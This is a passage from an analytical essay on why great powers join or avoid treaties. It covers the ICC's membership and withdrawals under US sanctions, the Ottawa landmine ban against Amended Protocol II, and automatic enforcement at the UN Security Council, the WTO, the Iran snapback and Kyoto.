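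Chapman and Chaudoin (2013), in *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that peaceful democracies, which can comply most easily, were the most likely to join, while nondemocracies with weak legal systems and a history of political violence tended to avoid ratification. They call this a "participation problem" because an effective court needs active members, but the states that fear it have the most reason to stay away. Dutton, in *Explaining State Commitment to the International Criminal Court*, similarly argues that states treat strong enforcement as a credible threat.

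The disagreement is about a fairly small group of violent states with weak institutions. Uganda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic joined in 2001 and 2002, while Sudan and Syria signed but never ratified. With so few cases, results can depend on how researchers measure violence and accountability, and on whether they compare violent autocracies with violent democracies or with peaceful ones.

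The motives of the states that joined are also unclear. Uganda, Congo and the Central African Republic soon asked the court to investigate conflicts on their own territory, where rebels were obvious suspects. A government that expects the court to pursue its enemies is not constraining itself, even if a researcher's data place it at high risk. Chapman and Chaudoin's reading is simpler and fits the general argument about selection better, but it does not explain why these three states joined.

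Neither study can show what a different statute would have achieved, because every state faced the same prosecutor and opt-outs, and the data include no treaty with a weaker court for comparison. The data also count the United States as one state among nearly two hundred.

### Sanctions and departures

The Montreal Protocol's members put pressure on outsiders, whereas the United States, an outsider to the ICC, is punishing the court and pressing its members to leave. The Trump administration objects to the court's investigation of American conduct in Afghanistan and to its warrants for Israeli leaders. It had sanctioned 13 current and former staff by the end of November 2026, according to ABC News' *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026). On 9 October it also sanctioned the whole institution, and Anderson (2026) reports in *US sanctions*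 that this has left the court in "survival mode". The October measures cut the court off from American banks, technology companies and the dollar, and gave American firms six months to end their dealings with it.

The United States also began a diplomatic campaign in July 2026 to persuade members to withdraw. An American official asked Chad on 23 July to reconsider its membership, and Chad announced its departure four days later, according to Quell's *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026). Anderson's *The US campaign against the ICC is heating up* (2026) reports that on 22 September President Trump called on every member to leave. Only Nauru, also known as Naoero, had heeded his call by 25 September, according to Arab News' *Only Naoero heeds Trump’s call to abandon ICC* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw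 from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026) reported the next departure, Tajikistan's, in November.

| State | Formal notice or announcement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Notice in June 2025 | Still a member; a new parliament voted to stay |
| Niger, Mali, Burkina Faso | Notices in June 2026 | Due to leave in June 2027 |
| Venezuela, Chad | Notices in July 2026 | Due to leave in July 2027 |
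| Nauru | Announced in September 2026 | Still a member |
| Tajikistan | Announced in November 2026 | Still a member |

If all seven departing states complete their withdrawals, membership will fall to 118. Before these withdrawals, only Burundi, in 2017, and the Philippines, in 2019, had left.

American pressure does not explain all of these decisions. The military governments of Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso announced theirs in 2025, before the campaign began, and accused the court of selective justice. In its formal notice, which the Dutch Treaty Database reproduces, Chad complained that nine of the court's 13 investigations concerned African countries. Most of the court's early African cases began at the countries' own request, as Quell notes, but the imbalance still makes membership harder to defend at home. Venezuela was under investigation when it gave notice, and Burundi and the Philippines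 had been under preliminary examination, the stage at which the prosecutor decides whether to seek an investigation.

These departures somewhat weaken the credible-commitment reading, because a promise is less credible if a government can leave when the court starts to scrutinize it. But under Article 127, reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, leaving takes a year and does not cancel earlier duties, including the duty to cooperate with proceedings that began before the state left. Rodrigo Duterte, who took the Philippines out in 2019 when he was president, went on trial in The Hague on 30 November 2026, but only because a later government let the court take custody of him.

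### Whether a weaker prosecutor would have brought the powers in

The great powers have cooperated with the court when the Security Council controlled its work. In 2005 Russia voted to refer the war in Darfur to the court, and the United States and China allowed the referral by abstaining. In 2011 all three voted to refer Libya, as did India, which then held a temporary seat. Both resolutions exempted the citizens of other nonparties who served in missions that the Council or the African Union had authorised. Washington, Beijing and Moscow might therefore have accepted a statute that let the court act only on such referrals.

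To meet the American objection, negotiators would have had to exempt nonparties' citizens as well as remove the prosecutor's independent power. The prosecutor opened the Afghan investigation without a referral, but the warrants for Israeli leaders followed a 2018 referral by Palestine, which the court treats as a member state. Even with both changes, two-thirds of the US Senate would have had to approve the treaty. The United States has still not joined the Law of the Sea convention, although states rewrote its seabed rules in 1994 to satisfy industrialised countries.

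The argument against these changes is that they would have left the court with little to do. The seven investigations that prosecutors opened on their own include those in Kenya, Burundi and the Philippines, whose governments had little reason to invite scrutiny of their own officials. If the court had also needed the consent of the suspect's state, it could not have issued a warrant for Putin without a Security Council referral, which Russia could have vetoed. More states might have joined, but mainly because the court no longer threatened them. By the reasoning of Downs and colleagues, the wider membership would have reflected a less demanding treaty.

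A weaker court could still have prosecuted rebels, defeated leaders and officials of states without a powerful ally on the Council. Those prosecutions would have had some value, but they would also have strengthened the complaint of selective justice that several members now give as a reason for leaving. A weaker prosecutor alone would probably not have persuaded any of the four powers to join. Larger changes might have attracted some of them, but would have removed most of the court's power over strong states.

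Members are now considering a similar bargain. ABC News reports that diplomats have circulated ideas for restricting the court's jurisdiction and barring the prosecution of sitting heads of state, while other supporters of the court oppose concessions. The Assembly moved its annual meeting from New York to The Hague because of American sanctions and visa restrictions, and ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) gives the meeting's closing date as 7 December. Seven-eighths of the members would have to ratify any amendment to the rules on jurisdiction. The same requirement has kept Article 124 in force since members agreed to delete it. The United States has not promised to join the court, or even to lift the sanctions, in return.

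## A strict landmine ban beside a flexible landmine protocol

Unlike the Rome Statute, the landmine ban has a weaker counterpart to compare it with, and states wrote both treaties within a year and a half. A protocol of May 1996 regulates anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close, and the Ottawa Convention of September 1997 bans them. The United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan have all joined the protocol but not the ban.

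### Rules that leave the weapon legal

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate injury, and states accept its detailed rules by joining separate protocols. The original protocol on mines did not cover civil wars, allowed mines that detectors could not find, and left the trade in mines unregulated. The members replaced it with the stricter *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II.

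Members may still make, store and lay anti-personnel mines. But according to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), each mine must contain enough metal for standard equipment to detect it. The technical annex sets the minimum at the equivalent of eight grams of iron. Hand-laid mines must either self-destruct or lie in a marked, fenced and guarded area. Of mines scattered from aircraft or artillery, no more than one in ten may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Whoever controls the land must clear it once the fighting ends, but the protocol sets no deadline.

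A state with old mines could declare on joining that it needed up to nine years to meet some of these technical standards. China, Pakistan and Russia did so. Each state could decide for itself whether to take this grace period, unlike under the Montreal Protocol.

The rules are modest partly because the CCW works by consensus. In 2006 its members discussed similar limits on anti-vehicle mines but could not agree on whether such mines must be detectable or how long they may stay active. A coordinator's report published by UNODA lists three options: binding rules, rules that each state could accept or reject, or non-binding advice. No protocol followed, so even an opt-out was not enough to get every government's agreement.

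### A ban with deadlines but no penalties

Campaigners and some governments had wanted much more in 1996. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, held a conference that October and invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Canada and its partners negotiated outside the CCW so that no single state could block them. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, and it took effect in March 1999.

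Members of the landmine ban promise never to use, make, acquire, store or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten. They cannot make reservations, and the treaty has no escape clause. The only flexibility is that members may keep a few mines for training and, if they cannot finish clearing their land in time, ask the other members for extensions of up to ten years each.

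Members have relied heavily on these extensions. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the annual report of the international campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, counts 32 members with current clearance deadlines, 26 of which have been clearing mines for 20 years or more. Thirteen requested extensions between January and October 2025. Most of these countries are poor, at war or heavily mined, so the managerial school's explanation, a lack of capacity, fits them well. It is less convincing for Greece, which still has stockpiled mines it should have destroyed by March 2008 and has faced no penalty.

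The treaty's procedure for suspected violations is slow and depends on members' political choices. Members can vote to send a fact-finding mission, but they never did in the treaty's first 25 years. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, another member, of laying new mines that had maimed Thai soldiers on their disputed border. The two countries fought for four days that month. Thailand asked the UN Secretary-General to obtain an explanation from Cambodia, which denies the charge and replied in October. The 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor still attributed the mines to "unconfirmed actors", according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

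| | Amended Protocol II | Ottawa Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Legal under conditions | Banned |
| Production and stockpiling | Legal | Banned; members destroy stocks within 4 years |
| Transfer | No transfers of prohibited mines, or of any mines to armed groups | Banned, except for training or destruction |
| Clearance | After active hostilities end | Within 10 years, with extensions |
| Flexibility on joining | Delay of up to 9 years for some technical rules | None |
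| Response to breach | Consultation | Requests for clarification; possible fact-finding mission |
| Withdrawal | One year's notice; no exit during a war | Six months' notice; no exit during a war |
| Members | Just over 100 | 162 |

The second table shows where the five powers stand. The information on production comes from ICBL-CMC's 2025 report.

| State | Joined Amended Protocol II | Joined the Ottawa Convention | Production of anti-personnel mines |
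|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1999 | No | Prohibited by a 2022 policy |
| China | 1998 | No | Not known to be active, but not renounced |
| Russia | 2005 | No | Apparently active |
| India | 1999 | No | Apparently active |
| Pakistan | 1999 | No | Not known to be active, but not renounced |

### What the United States asked for in Oslo

The United States did not join the talks on a ban until August 1997, weeks before the final negotiating conference opened in Oslo. President Clinton had called for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines in 1994, but his military commanders wanted to keep them to defend South Korea. Seoul is about 50 kilometres from the border, and American planners expected minefields to slow a North Korean attack long enough for reinforcements to arrive.

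American negotiators therefore asked for an exception for the Korean Peninsula. They also wanted to delay the treaty from taking effect until many states had ratified it, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Alternatively, a state could postpone some obligations for nine years, the period Amended Protocol II had allowed. The negotiators also asked for a definition that would let the United States keep weapons that scatter anti-personnel mines among anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from removing them. Finally, they sought stronger verification and an easier right to withdraw when a state's supreme interests were at stake.

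The other governments had several reasons to refuse. Many states have a dangerous border, so an exception for Korea would have invited requests for others. A nine-year delay would have allowed armies to keep laying mines that would injure civilians for decades. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which had close ties to several delegations, opposed all exceptions because it wanted to stigmatise the weapon itself, which is hard to do if the strongest member may still use it. The conference could decide by a two-thirds vote, so the United States had no veto. It won an extra day to look for support, failed to find enough, and withdrew its proposals on 17 September. The conference adopted the treaty the next day.

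Later events suggest that the delay would have been a poor bargain. In 1998 Clinton said that the United States would join by 2006 if it could find alternatives to its mines. President Bush dropped that goal in 2004 and decided to keep some mines indefinitely. A nine-year delay from 1999 would have ended in 2008, while he was still in office. The Senate might also have rejected the treaty.

The case for the Korean exception is better. In 2014 and again in 2022, the United States gave up anti-personnel mines everywhere except Korea, which is roughly what a treaty with that exception would have required. But President Trump cancelled the first of these policies in 2020. Treaty membership might have made the commitment harder to reverse, or the United States might have left the treaty. The other governments could not have known in 1997 which was more likely, and finding out would have meant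 accepting a permanent gap in the ban.

### How states outside the ban have behaved

Supporters of the ban argue that it has also restrained states that never joined. The best evidence is that, of the more than 50 states that once made anti-personnel mines, as many as 40 have stopped, including four nonmembers (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States). ICBL-CMC lists 12 nonmembers that make mines or have not renounced making them, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be making them now. ICBL-CMC campaigns for the ban, so it has an interest in showing that the ban works, but it also publishes evidence against members, and no government body collects comparable information.

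The American policy of 2022 is unusually direct evidence of the Ottawa Convention's influence. Although the United States had rejected the treaty, it promised that, outside Korea, it would not help anyone do what the treaty prohibits.

Trade is a weaker case. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in October 1992, five years before the ban existed, and several other exporters announced limits before the Oslo conference. The same public campaign pushed governments towards both these early limits and the treaty, so it is difficult to say how much the treaty added. But apart from any stigma, the treaty made it illegal for more than 160 countries to buy the mines, so exporters lost most of their possible customers.

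Votes at the United Nations are even weaker evidence. Each year the General Assembly urges all states to join the ban. Support rose from 142 votes in 1997 to 173 in 2024, when Russia alone voted against and 14 states, including the United States, India and Pakistan, abstained. But a state can vote in favour without taking on any obligation. Singapore supports the resolution while defending its right to acquire mines, and it remains on ICBL-CMC's list of producers.

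Restraint has been least reliable where armies thought mines would help them. Russia has used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022, including some it made as recently as 2021. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since ICBL-CMC began reporting in 1999. In late 2024 the Biden administration announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, contradicting its own policy and apparently ending a 32-year moratorium. As a member of the ban, Ukraine had no right to accept them.

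Casualty figures cannot show whether the strict ban or the flexible protocol works better. Recorded deaths and injuries fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, then rose to 6,279 in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025. These totals include victims of other unexploded weapons. In 2024 factory-made anti-personnel mines caused about a quarter of the casualties, and improvised mines, mostly the work of armed groups, caused about a third. Many victims step on mines from wars that ended years earlier. Myanmar and Syria, both outside the ban, accounted for half of the casualties in 2025, but the Syrian figure rose by more than 50 percent mainly because civilians were returning home after the fall of the Assad government.

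The treaty's effect on its own members is easier to see. Ninety-four of them have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The number of countries and territories with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), a summary by a charity that clears mines, reports that teams cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 mines in 2025. Some of this work would have happened without the treaty, as wars ended and donors paid for clearance. The United States was among the three largest donors in 2024, so a state outside the ban has helped members meet their deadlines.

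### Five members leave

Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all border Russia, and all five have left the ban.

| | Baltic states | Finland | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave notice | 27 June 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| Left the treaty | 27 December 2025 | 10 January 2026 | 20 February 2026 |

These withdrawals were lawful. The five states can now make, buy and lay anti-personnel mines, and the other members have no power to stop them. Zaghloul (2026) reports in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* that Finland plans to buy a million mines for €100 million and expects production to begin in 2028. Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined in 2012.

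Military need does not fully explain the decisions. Finland's armed forces said in 2022 that they did not consider the mines a critical capability. In January 2024 the Latvian army advised against leaving the treaty, and its commander said other weapons did the same job better. Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that his forces could defend the country without leaving the treaty. Three months later, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended withdrawal, saying they wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". They may have been responding to new intelligence or to lessons from Ukraine. They may also have wanted to show Russia and their own voters that they were serious about defence.

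The withdrawal clause probably encouraged them to act early. If a departing state is at war when its six months' notice ends, it remains a member until the war is over. The drafters wanted to stop armies from abandoning the ban when they were most tempted to use mines. But a government that fears an invasion has to leave while it is still at peace, even if it may never need mines. When Finland's prime minister announced the plan to withdraw in April 2025, he acknowledged that his country faced no immediate military threat.

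An escape clause for members under attack might have persuaded some of these states to stay, because they could have waited to see whether war came. But the clause would have had to permit stockpiles as well, since minefields are most useful if an army has stored the mines and trained to lay them before an invasion. The mines would also have endangered civilians long after the emergency ended. And many governments at war claim to be victims of aggression, so many could have invoked the clause.

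### Ukraine's attempted suspension

Ukraine could not leave the same way because a withdrawal would not have taken effect until its war with Russia ended. On 18 July 2025, it instead notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty does not provide for suspension. Canada, the UN and legal experts reject the move, according to Global Rift.

Ukraine relies on the Vienna Convention's rule about a fundamental change of circumstances. It says it joined the ban counting on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. Ukraine argues that Russia's invasion removed an essential basis of its consent to the ban.

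ICBL-CMC replies that the change must be one the parties did not foresee, whereas the ban expressly applies in wartime and forbids withdrawal during a war. This objection is strong, because a treaty about a weapon of war can hardly lapse when a war begins, and the International Court of Justice interpreted the rule narrowly when Hungary invoked it. ICBL-CMC also argues that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out the claim during armed conflict. That goes too far, since the convention, under Article 73, only leaves open any questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities.

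Ukraine therefore most likely remains a full member and breaks the treaty whenever its forces use anti-personnel mines. Its soldiers' posts on social media indicate that they have done so, although the scale is unclear. Under Amended Protocol II, such posts would be much weaker evidence of a violation, because an observer would need to know whether the minefield was fenced and whether the mines would self-destruct. A total ban makes violations easier to recognise, but it has not made other members more willing to punish them, and few governments want to penalise a country for how it defends itself against invasion.

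### More members or more of the mines

The ban has about 60 more members than the protocol, contrary to the expectation that deeper treaties attract fewer members. But the ban required little of the many states that had no military use for mines. It had no penalties, and it offered mine-affected countries help with clearance. States that had already given up mines also had little reason to join a protocol on how to use them. The ban was deep mainly for states that relied on mines, and those states stayed out or left.

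The protocol does better than the ban if participation is measured by the share of mines that members hold. In the late 2010s campaigners estimated that the five powers together held about 45 million anti-personnel mines, more than half of them Russian. The protocol's flexible terms still did not bring in Iran, North Korea or Syria, which have joined neither treaty.

Joining the protocol also didn't require the major holders of landmines to change much. During a military standoff with Pakistan in 2001–02, India laid an estimated two million mines along the border. Both countries were members, and the protocol permits such minefields if the army marks, fences and guards them. Russia was a member when it began using mines across Ukraine. By Downs and colleagues' reasoning, these countries could join because the protocol left them free to do most of what they wanted.

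The two treaties have nevertheless worked better together than either would have alone. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states still belong to Amended Protocol II, so they must use detectable mines and fence off any that do not self-destruct. The protocol may also have made it easier to refuse the ban, since a government that stays out can point to the rules it has accepted.

The two landmine treaties show that a demanding treaty can succeed without the great powers when its members benefit regardless of who else joins. A farmer in Mozambique benefits from a cleared field however many mines China stockpiles, so most members gained from the ban even though the states with the largest stockpiles stayed out. Finland's position was different, because giving up mines could weaken its defence against a neighbour that had kept them. Neither treaty has hard enforcement, so their records do not show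 how many states would have joined a ban with automatic penalties.

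## How much automatic enforcement great powers have accepted

Great powers have accepted some automatic enforcement in trade, climate and nuclear agreements, but rarely from start to finish. Punishing a breach takes four steps:

1. Detection: an inspector, a rival or an injured state notices conduct that may break the treaty.
2. Finding: someone with authority decides that it does.
3. Authorisation: someone permits or orders a penalty.
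4. Execution: someone carries the penalty out.

A treaty can make some of these steps automatic and leave the others to governments. Suppose the penalty is 20, and the chances of getting through the four steps are 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 0.5. The violator expects to lose 20 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.5, or 7.2. A powerful state needs a veto at only one step to reduce its expected loss to zero.

### The veto in the Security Council

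The UN Charter of 1945 lets the Security Council order sanctions or military force when it finds a threat to peace, and every UN member must carry out its decisions. But each of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto the finding and any sanctions or force that would follow. They cannot veto procedural decisions, such as whether to discuss a subject. A Council member involved in a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but it may vote on sanctions against itself.

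The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled this formula at Yalta in February 1945, before most of the other founding states had any say. Many smaller states objected at the San Francisco conference that spring. Tom Connally, an American senator and delegate, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up a copy of the draft. The conference kept the veto, and the US Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

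The Senate had refused to join the League of Nations, whose 1919 covenant had more automatic enforcement. All members were supposed to cut off trade immediately with any member that went to war in breach of the covenant. This is only weak evidence that the veto made the difference, because the League's critics in the Senate objected mainly to a promise to defend other members' territory. In 1921 the League's members agreed that each would judge for itself whether a breach had occurred, so the trade cutoff was no longer automatic in practice.

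The veto helped bring all five permanent members into the UN and has since protected them from its penalties. The Security Council has never imposed sanctions on any of them. The day after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion.

### Reverse consensus at the WTO

The WTO went much further. Under the GATT, members adopted a panel's ruling only by consensus, which the WTO defines as no member present formally objecting, so the losing country could block the ruling against it. According to *Arrested Norm Development*, the European Economic Community conceded in 1988 that this might seem illogical.

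The WTO's founders reversed the earlier rule with effect from 1995. Members now adopt a ruling unless there is a consensus against it (Palmeter and Mavroidis, *Adoption and Implementation of Reports*, 2012). The winning country would have to join that consensus, so in practice nobody can stop a ruling this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade Organization (WTO)* (2012) describes three automatic decisions: setting up a panel, adopting its ruling and authorising retaliation.

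A country can still delay the first of these. On 24 November 2026 the United States objected to Brazil's request for a panel on extra American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again, the United States cannot block the panel on its own.

The United States had reasons to accept automatic enforcement in the 1990s. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* reports that the WTO's architects, including the United States, expected enforceable rules to make trade more predictable and prevent cycles of retaliation. The United States had brought more GATT complaints than any other country, and losing governments had blocked some of the rulings it won. Its trading partners gained some protection from the tariffs Washington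 had often imposed on its own judgement, because members promised to take disputes to the WTO instead.

The penalties were also limited. A member can retaliate only after the violator has had a reasonable time to comply, and only up to the value of the trade the member is losing, with nothing for past losses. The violator can keep its measure if it accepts the retaliation. The United States also believed that the security exception let it judge its most sensitive trade measures for itself, and it could leave the WTO with six months' notice.

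By the standard of Downs and colleagues, this limit is too low whenever the violator gains more from a breach than the victim loses. The effect of retaliation also depends on the size of the country imposing it. In 2002 arbitrators let the European Union retaliate against an American tax break for exporters by up to about $4 billion a year. The EU began imposing tariffs in March 2004, and Congress repealed the tax break that October. Antigua and Barbuda won a case over American restrictions on online gambling and the right to retaliate by $21 million a year, but the United States did not lift the restrictions. Cherie Taylor, a law professor, finds that losing countries have used gaps in the rules to put off compliance for long periods, and sometimes permanently.

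### How the United States regained a veto

Members still choose the seven judges of the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, by ordinary consensus rather than reverse consensus, so one country can block every appointment. The United States began doing so in 2017 and continued under presidents of both parties. By 11 December 2019 only one judge remained, too few to hear an appeal. The European Union's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026) notes that the WTO has not guaranteed binding resolution of disputes since that day.

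WTO members cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, so a country that loses before a panel can suspend the case indefinitely by appealing to the empty Appellate Body. The United States did this in February 2026 after China won a ruling against American clean-energy tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). The EU and Indonesia had each appealed parts of a ruling on steel duties in November 2025.

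On 24 November 2026 the United States rejected, for the 102nd time, a proposal to fill the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body, although 132 members sponsored it. The United States argues that the judges created obligations that governments had never accepted, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Kanth (2025) reports in *US blocks Appellate Body appointments, highlighting its sovereignty* that the American delegation also spoke of preserving national sovereignty.

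The American complaint reflects a real weakness in the design. Reverse consensus makes a ruling almost impossible to stop, even if most governments think it is wrong. Members can override the judges' interpretation by a three-quarters vote but have never done so. A government that disliked the overall direction of the rulings had few options besides blocking appointments. A less sympathetic explanation is that the United States kept losing cases over its antidumping duties and no longer thought the system worthwhile. Both explanations are probably partly true.

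Some of the automatic enforcement still works. *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US* reports that members authorised retaliation over American duties on olives, in a case with no pending appeal. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the American delegation agreed that reverse consensus would apply to a panel report in another dispute, unless one of the parties appealed first. Members that want binding appeals, including China and the EU, have set up a separate arrangement for arbitrating them, which the United States has not joined.

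### The snapback in the Iran deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members, Germany and the EU to limit its nuclear programme and admit inspectors in return for relief from UN sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously in Resolution 2231. Its text, which United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reproduces, includes a procedure known as snapback for restoring the sanctions:

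1. Any state in the deal can notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day.

The resolution to continue sanctions relief needs at least nine votes and no veto from a permanent member (RFE/RL, 2025). Russia or China could ordinarily veto new sanctions on Iran, but under snapback any permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto the relief. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a "reverse veto".

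Russia and China gave up their veto over the return of UN sanctions, but only for sanctions on Iran and only under a procedure due to expire after ten years, in October 2025. Restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to business contracts that the 2015 nuclear deal allowed. The Security Council resolution also states that the deal sets no precedent for any other country. Iran kept its own way out by announcing that it would treat any return of the sanctions as grounds to stop complying with the deal.

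Snapback is automatic only if other states accept that a state has validly triggered it. In 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States tried to use it to restore UN sanctions. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members, including Britain and France, rejected its claim that it was still entitled to do so, and the sanctions were not restored.

Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August 2025. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that they offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. They judged that Iran had not engaged seriously with the offer. On 19 September the resolution to continue sanctions relief got only four votes, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, according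 to the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*. A Russian and Chinese proposal for more time also failed, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

### How Russia and China responded

Russia, China and Iran deny that the sanctions are back. Their best legal argument is that the European states skipped required steps. Under the deal, a dispute goes through a joint commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board before it reaches the Council. The Europeans began this procedure in 2020, but the commission never met to consider the complaint. Sedehi notes that the Europeans had earlier accused Iran of failing to exhaust the same procedure. However, the paragraph of Resolution 2231 that restores the sanctions requires only a notification and 30 days without a vote to continue sanctions relief. Russia and China also argue that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025 and that the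 sanctions ended with it.

Their objections matter because the restored sanctions rely on a committee of all the Council's members, which works by consensus. The committee has no chair, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In April 2026 Russia and China opposed an American request to update the list of sanctioned people and companies, and rejected the candidates for a panel of experts that would look for violations. In March they could not stop the Council from discussing the committee's work, because the question was procedural and they lost the vote 11 to 2.

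Russia and China cannot end the sanctions or the committee by veto because neither has a fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes of the committee. The panel of experts did need renewal, and on 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension that eleven members had voted for. The United States will now concentrate on appointing a chair and updating the list, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reports that France and its allies may set up their own monitoring team, as several countries did after Russia ended the North Korean panel in 2024.

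Snapback therefore worked as designed up to the third step. The sanctions are in force for the states that recognise them, which can freeze Iranian assets and refuse arms sales. But the Council can no longer agree on who is violating them, and the two powers that reject them are among Iran's most important partners. Sedehi expects some other states to use the legal dispute as a reason not to apply the sanctions.

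The sanctions' effect on Iran's nuclear programme is much harder to judge. Inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, before snapback began. The two countries attacked again in February 2026. Any change in Iran's conduct since then could be due to the war as much as to the sanctions.

### Kyoto's preset penalty

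The Kyoto Protocol's members agreed in 2001 on penalties for missing a target and formally adopted them in 2005. Experts review each country's emissions reports. A ten-member enforcement branch then decides whether the country has complied, by a three-quarters vote that must include a majority from industrialised countries and a majority from developing ones. No government has a veto. A country that exceeds its limit loses 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of excess, must submit a plan for returning to compliance, and may not sell emission credits.

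A country could escape the main penalty by negotiating a larger allowance for the next period. Suppose a country may emit 100 million tonnes in one period and exceeds that limit by 20 million. It loses 26 million tonnes from its next allowance, so an allowance of 100 million would fall to 74 million. But the country could hold out for an allowance of 126 million, which would cancel the penalty. It could also refuse to accept any target for the next period. The protocol also required an amendment before the penalties could be legally binding, and members never adopted one.

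The branch did apply smaller penalties. It suspended Greece from emissions trading for several months in 2008 because of faults in its accounting, and later suspended Ukraine and others. These countries corrected the faults and got their trading rights back.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to keep its average emissions in 2008–12 to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17 percent above it. In December 2011 its environment minister said that meeting the target would mean buying about C$14 billion of foreign credits, and Canada gave a year's notice of withdrawal. It left on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the period ended and well before the protocol's enforcement branch could judge its compliance.

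The penalty probably had little to do with this decision, because Canada had already said it would not take on a target for the next period and so had no future allowance to lose. The decision did save it the cost of buying credits, which was harder to defend at home because its largest trading partner, the United States, had no Kyoto target.

### When powers accept automatic penalties

The table shows who controls each step in the four cases.

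| | Security Council | WTO | Iran snapback | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | Any state can raise a case | Injured member complains | Inspectors and member states | Expert review |
| **Finding** | Permanent members have a veto | Automatic until 2019; loser can now block it by appealing | One state's notification | Expert vote, no veto |
| **Authorisation** | Permanent members have a veto | Automatic once a ruling stands | Automatic after 30 days | Preset |
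| **Execution** | All members, under a duty to comply | Injured member, if it chooses | Member states; oversight committee needs consensus | Depends on the next target |
| **Flexibility** | The veto itself | Escape clauses; exit on six months' notice | Ten-year expiry; protection for past contracts | Tradable credits; forest allowances; exit on one year's notice |
| **Outcome** | All five powers joined; none has faced sanctions | United States joined, often complied, then disabled appeals | Sanctions returned; Russia and China reject them | United States stayed out; Canada left |

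Great powers have been most willing to give up a veto when they expected the penalty to fall on someone else. Russia and China did so when they accepted snapback in the 2015 Iran deal. The United States expected to be a frequent complainant at the WTO. Russia accepted Kyoto's penalties when its emissions were already far below their 1990 level, so it ran almost no risk of incurring them. But Russia and China rejected snapback ten years after the Iran deal, when they had more reason to protect Iran.

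Limited penalties help explain why the United States tolerated many WTO rulings against it for more than twenty years. It could estimate what losing a case would cost, and it could afford to lose. Such limits are less useful when a violation could bring a decisive military advantage.

For a great power, control over one step of enforcement may be a good substitute for the right to leave, so easy exit explains less about why these states accept enforcement than it might seem to. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, yet all five powers joined, each with a veto in the Security Council. The United States could leave the WTO but has preferred to stay, keep its trading rights and block appointments to its Appellate Body. Canada, which had no veto over Kyoto's enforcement branch, left the protocol.

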